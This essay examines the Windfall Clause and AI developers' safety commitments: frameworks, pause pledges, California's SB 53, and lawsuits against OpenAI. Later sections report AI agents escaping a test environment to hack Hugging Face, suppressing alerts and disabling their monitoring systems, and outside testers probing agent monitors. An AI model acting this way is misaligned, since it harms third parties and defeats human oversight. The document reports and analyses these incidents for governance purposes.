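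O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost at signing, not by what the company eventually pays. They compare the clause to stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, a year in which investors valued the company at $100 million, and he later exercised them for more than $5.3 billion. The grant would look absurd in hindsight but was probably reasonable at the time. In any case, payments under the illustrative brackets would exceed a tenth of profits only if profits exceeded about 1.9 per cent of gross world product.

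The argument requires directors to believe that signing the clause is good for the company. A board that admitted to acting out of pure generosity would weaken its defence. Delaware law therefore most readily protects CSR that serves the company's interests, which Friedman called window dressing.

To show that the expected cost is low, O’Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on its first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion, for a total of $488.12 billion. They assume that it owes the same amount every year forever, and they reduce each payment by 10 per cent for every year after 2019:

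$488.12 billion × (0.9⁴¹ + 0.9⁴² + …) = $488.12 billion × 0.9⁴¹ ÷ 0.1 ≈ $64.9 billion

If the company has a 1 per cent chance of earning such profits, the expected cost is about $649 million. This figure discounts at 10 per cent by multiplying by 0.9 for each year. The usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.08 billion.

The assumed probability affects the estimate more than the method does. With a 10 per cent chance, the original method gives about $6.5 billion, more than a tenth of what Apple, the second most profitable company in the world, earned in 2018. O'Keefe and colleagues compare their $649 million with the $414 million that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year. But this compares a permanent obligation with a single year's gifts. Discounted in the same way, giving at Gilead's 2015 rate forever would cost about $4.1 billion. The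 clause would cost less than that at a probability of 1 per cent and more at 10 per cent.

### A costly signal at a low price

O'Keefe and colleagues also call the clause a "convincing, costly signal" of a company's intention to develop AI ethically. A costly signal shows sincerity because an insincere company would be unwilling to pay for it, but their legal argument depends on the clause being cheap. O'Keefe acknowledged this difficulty in an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), where he said it would cost him very little to promise that he would give most of a trillion dollars to charity if he ever had that much.

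O'Keefe and colleagues' 2020 report also addresses a related objection, that the clause cannot bring the public large benefits if it costs companies so little. They reply that people would gain from stability and better norms even if no windfall ever came. They add that companies discount distant costs steeply, while society should not discount a lasting concentration of power in the same way. These replies explain why a promise that costs little might be worth having, but not why it would show that a company is sincere. They also argue that signing is evidence that a company does *not* expect a windfall soon, since directors who expected one could hardly justify the cost, and this makes signing even weaker evidence of sincerity.

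A better defence of the Windfall Clause is that it is an enforceable contract. A company that signs gives up the option of breaking its promise, which is little loss unless it planned to do so. On this view, even a clause with a low expected cost could distinguish companies that mean to keep their promise from those that don't, provided that the contract is hard to escape.

O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that signing the Windfall Clause becomes more expensive every year as advanced AI gets closer. Signing later is therefore a more convincing signal, but it leaves directors with a weaker legal defence.

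### Escaping the contract

The AI researcher Jan Leike doubted in 2020 that any such contract would hold. He argued that a company facing a payment of trillions of dollars could rationally spend almost that much to escape it, while the clause's drafters would have to foresee every loophole years earlier on a small budget. In his example, $10 million is spent on drafting to protect a $10 trillion windfall, a ratio of one to a million. He was unsure whether courts had ever handled a case much more lopsided than one to a thousand.

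O’Keefe and colleagues close some of the gaps by having the clause cover a signatory's subsidiaries and count money from selling AI assets as profit. The contract could also make the company pay the other side's legal fees and share any AI that gave it an advantage in court. Spending more on lawyers presumably brings diminishing returns. Leike also exaggerates the temptation to escape the clause. He imagined a company with $11 trillion in yearly profits spending up to $10 trillion to do so, but under the illustrative brackets it would owe about $1.7 trillion in 2060. That is still an enormous incentive, and O’Keefe and colleagues concede that other loopholes probably remain.

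John Bridge, then a law student, asked what an English court could do if a developer breached the clause by selling its technology to an outsider before anyone could prove how valuable it would become. The body that should have received the windfall could sue for damages, but a judge who considered the windfall speculative might award very little. The court also would not order the developer to perform the contract if this meant breaking its agreement with a buyer who had acted in good faith. The developer might therefore do better by breaking its promise and risking a lawsuit. The clause is lawful to sign because a windfall is improbable, but that improbability could also make a breach hard to punish.

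Bridge suggested letting a panel of experts set the damages, or promising shares instead of cash, since English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique. His analysis covers only English law. O'Keefe and colleagues, writing about American law, expect courts to treat the clause as a binding contract or charitable pledge. They also think a Delaware court would refuse to let shareholders block a payment, because blocking it would harm innocent recipients.

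The pseudonymous writer Larks worries more about what happens if the clause works. In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023), Larks argues that the clause would take money from a broad group of shareholders and let managers decide where it goes. A chief executive who owns a tenth of a company normally has a claim on a tenth of its profits. If the clause took half the profits, that claim would fall to a twentieth, but the executive might also direct the donated half. Executives with strong political views may prefer that, and may race harder to win such power or keep it from a rival. Larks suggests that companies fix the beneficiaries in advance.

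One reader objected that under the designs in the 2020 report, the money would go into a trust outside the company's control. Larks answered that managers would still have great discretion over how to set up the trust. The original proposal partly supports this, since it suggests winning companies over by allowing them "some influence over how the windfall is spent". But the incentive is much weaker for smaller windfalls, because at 2 per cent of GWP the donated share is about a tenth of profits rather than half.

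### What the labs adopted instead

No leading AI developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause, and in 2023 Larks knew of no company that had created a legally binding trust for one. The immediate cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Anthropic was still losing billions of dollars when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). A promise tied to profits would therefore have cost it nothing at first.

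OpenAI had adopted a related idea in 2019, when it created a "capped-profit" company controlled by its nonprofit. The first investors could earn at most one hundred times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit for charitable purposes. In a large enough windfall, OpenAI would have given away far more under this cap than under the Windfall Clause's illustrative brackets.

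In its restructuring of October 2025, OpenAI dropped the cap on investors' returns and turned the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. This resembles the share-based clause that Bridge recommended, and O'Keefe had also thought stock might work better than cash. A stake of that size could yield more than the illustrative brackets, which take about 18 per cent of profits when profits reach 10 per cent of GWP. But in exchange, the nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the cap.

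The public had no contract with OpenAI that it could use to defend the cap. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, oversaw the restructuring and negotiated conditions before letting it proceed. They can enforce those conditions. The Foundation can also appoint and remove the company's directors, but at the time of the restructuring nearly the same people sat on both boards.

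Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it added a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a single special share and elects four of the seven directors (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). It can also block some company decisions (Bilanz, 2026, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*). The November offering and a private sale alongside it gave the new investors little control, though they raised about $117 billion after costs by the company's estimate (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The structure Anthropic proposed in October gave its seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and left the trust to elect most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

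Friedman would have little reason to object to either company's status, since he made an exception for owners who agree to a purpose other than profit, and investors can read the terms before they buy. But that purpose is hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over its directors' failure to balance profit against the public purpose only if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Members of the public cannot sue, even if the purpose is to benefit them. Directors meet their duty to balance the two if they make an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment might approve. This test is almost as lenient as the business judgment rule. The status also does not require a company to give away any particular share of its profits. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's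 benefit* (2026) describes the company's share-offering documents as leaving it "wiggle room" on its promise.

Anthropic's trust has a more direct remedy because it can replace the directors it elects. Outsiders cannot easily judge how secure that power is, since the trust agreement was not public in October 2026. loops presumes that the agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

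## Safety commitments of the leading AI developers

The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks for deciding which models are too dangerous to build or release. These frameworks set out how a company will test its most capable models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The company tests each new model for that ability and promises specific safeguards once a model has it. In some early frameworks, the company also promised to stop if it could not get the safeguards ready in time.

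These promises are more specific than Google's AI principles, but critics still call some of them safety-washing, because the company writes the rules, can revise them when they become inconvenient, and judges its own compliance. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, makes this case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. It repeats former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler's remark that companies should not grade their own homework, and adds that they also write the standards.

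In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had classified as "High" in cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this classification required safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that the model's developers did not intend. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI may well have always meant the rule that way, but it resolved the ambiguity in its own favour when it released the model, and no outside body could overrule it.

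### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The most systematic comparison of these commitments is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition came out in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. These are the overall grades, with those for the two domains closest to the frameworks:

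| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels. They also questioned who inside each company could enforce a framework. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and the reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

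Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models for others to run and adapt, since their customers choose the safety controls. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much one severe reviewer lowered an average.

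A good grade may also be weak evidence of good results. The reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence collected up to 3 June. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One incident does not discredit the ranking, but it resembles the case of the chemical plants that met Responsible Care's standards without polluting less. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old policies with the new ones.

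### Anthropic's revised pledge

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The version in force from May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

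Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. In place of the old pledge, Anthropic promises a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public goals, on which it will grade its own progress, and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. An appendix on competitors retains a narrower promise to delay, which applies if Anthropic has a significant lead over its rivals and cannot show that the risk of catastrophe is low.

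Anthropic gave two main reasons. One was that the capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. A test may fail to show that a model is dangerous without showing that it is safe. The other was that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be no safer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

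The competition argument is serious, because a pause by one company does little good if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later. But Anthropic also had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. It had hoped other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, and to some extent they did. GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. However, the commitment to pause, which mattered most to critics, did not spread, because those laws did not require it.

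The index's reviewers called the industry's retreat a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse its change. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in the Future of Life Institute's web summary that companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates Anthropic's plans, though its new policy leaves more room for such a release than the old one did.

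The revision also makes the promise weaker evidence of Anthropic's commitment to safety. A company has the most to lose from stopping when rivals are close behind, so a promise to stop even then would be a strong sign of commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay only when it is well ahead and has the least to lose, and it judges for itself whether it is ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of an industry-wide slowdown or pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop together under verifiable terms, and neither has offered to stop first.

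By July 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, the ninth version since 2023 according to its changelog. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this quickly, and openly publishing a change is better than quietly breaching the policy. But such frequent revision means that nobody can plan around the policy, and stability was one of Wagner's criteria for a serious commitment.

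### What departures reveal

Promises of staff and computing power are easier to check than promises about future models. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

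Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to its promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its research groups. Closing the team proves little by itself, because a company can do safety work elsewhere, perhaps better. The reported shortfall in computing power is stronger evidence because OpenAI had promised a specific amount. If the reports are right, OpenAI broke a measurable promise, but it has never published figures that would settle the matter.

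The resignations of February 2026 are harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned in a public letter that "the world is in peril" and said he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not accuse the company of breaking a particular commitment, and the dangers he listed went well beyond AI. He left two weeks before Anthropic published its revised policy, which he did not mention in his letter. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She objected that the company would be tempted to exploit what users had confided to it, a concern that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

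An employee who gives up a well-paid job in protest is probably sincere and may know things that outsiders don't, but may still be wrong about the company, and readers can't check the claims in a vague resignation letter. Silence from former employees is also weak evidence that a company is keeping its commitments. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, so his resignation cast doubt on OpenAI's safety commitments but not on whether a commercial lab could keep such commitments.

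### California's SB 53

In September 2025 California enacted a law that gives some of these promises legal force. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026 and requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices while giving the government power to check their claims. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The state's attorney general can sue over violations.

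The California Legislature weakened SB 53 before passing it. A legislative analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August, a month after the hack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

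In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, California's AI safety law (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to satisfy the law. The company said in the framework that it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The safeguards depend on the tier. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

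OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had just demonstrated. An unpublished assessment might exist, or OpenAI might argue that another test served the same purpose. California does not appear to have acted under SB 53 over the missing tiers, so no court has decided who is right.

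The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for OpenAI. The law also lets a company choose the rules it must obey, a weakness that a larger fine would not fix. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that the only requirement was to "follow through" on them. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise less. OpenAI now has one document for its legal obligations and another, the Preparedness Framework, that includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", according to its announcement. If courts treat only the first as binding, the more ambitious promises will remain voluntary.

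### The attorneys general

Consumer-protection law can also be used to enforce safety promises. A company that advertises safety may be liable for deceiving the public, whether or not it has a framework. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that it made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while it does these things. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it had built age-specific protections that many rivals lack. States had used the same legal approach to win $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI,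 Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), so such lawsuits threaten developers with far larger payments than SB 53 does.

Those cases are about a consumer product, but a suit filed on 16 November by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concerns the safety of development itself. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company days later. OpenAI had told the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight. Bonta says these assurances were misleading and that the company failed to follow its internal policies. He brought the case under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws and did not list SB 53 among its legal grounds. Boone (2026) reported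 in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem every major lab had identified. No court has ruled on any of these claims. Bonta must show that particular statements were misleading, which is harder than showing that the tests went badly, since a company can describe its precautions honestly and still have them fail.

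### Evidence of restraint

Some of the labs' conduct is difficult to dismiss as public relations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Losing eleven days is a real setback in a close race. But the company was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face attack, and it decided for itself when the work was safe to resume. The pause shows that OpenAI can stop for a short time after a failure, but the pledges that companies weakened were about stopping before a failure, for as long as necessary.

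OpenAI has also published reports of its agents' misbehaviour, including agents that suppressed alerts and disabled the systems monitoring them. Bonta cited that disclosure against the company in his lawsuit. He also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, although it had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI could be publishing more than its rivals while still choosing which incidents to disclose.

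Outside access reduces the need to trust that choice. In 2025 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, review its report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR saw material that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and broadly agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the argument. In 2026 a METR researcher spent several weeks trying to get past Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found weaknesses. A company interested only in its image would have little reason to invite such work. Still, METR came by invitation and could publish its disagreement but not block a release, whereas the nuclear industry's assessors could take their findings to a regulator with the power to shut a plant.

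Anthropic's most visibly costly commitment was its limits on military use. In early 2026, around the time it gave up its pause pledge, it refused the Pentagon's demand to drop those limits and lost the contract. Later that year, journalists asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic had kept its commitment at considerable expense, but the commitment allowed more military use than many people would have guessed.

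### The charge of exaggerated danger

Other critics accuse the labs of overstating the danger. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic was pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening governments into passing rules that would burden smaller competitors. Warnings can also work as advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable. Mistral made a related complaint to Axios, saying that it is a risk in itself for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

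Events in 2026 made the danger harder to dismiss as invention. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used operating systems and browsers and could write working attacks on them. The victim of the Hugging Face attack was a real company. The labs may still be seeking an advantage, since a true warning can also be profitable. But SB 53 is a poor example of regulatory capture, because its framework requirement applies only to large developers, and OpenAI, a supposed beneficiary, fought it.

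The two accusations are compatible, because a company can play up the power of its technology while overstating its ability to control it. Bonta comes close to combining them in his complaint. He notes that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and alleges that the company was meanwhile giving the public misleading assurances about its safeguards.
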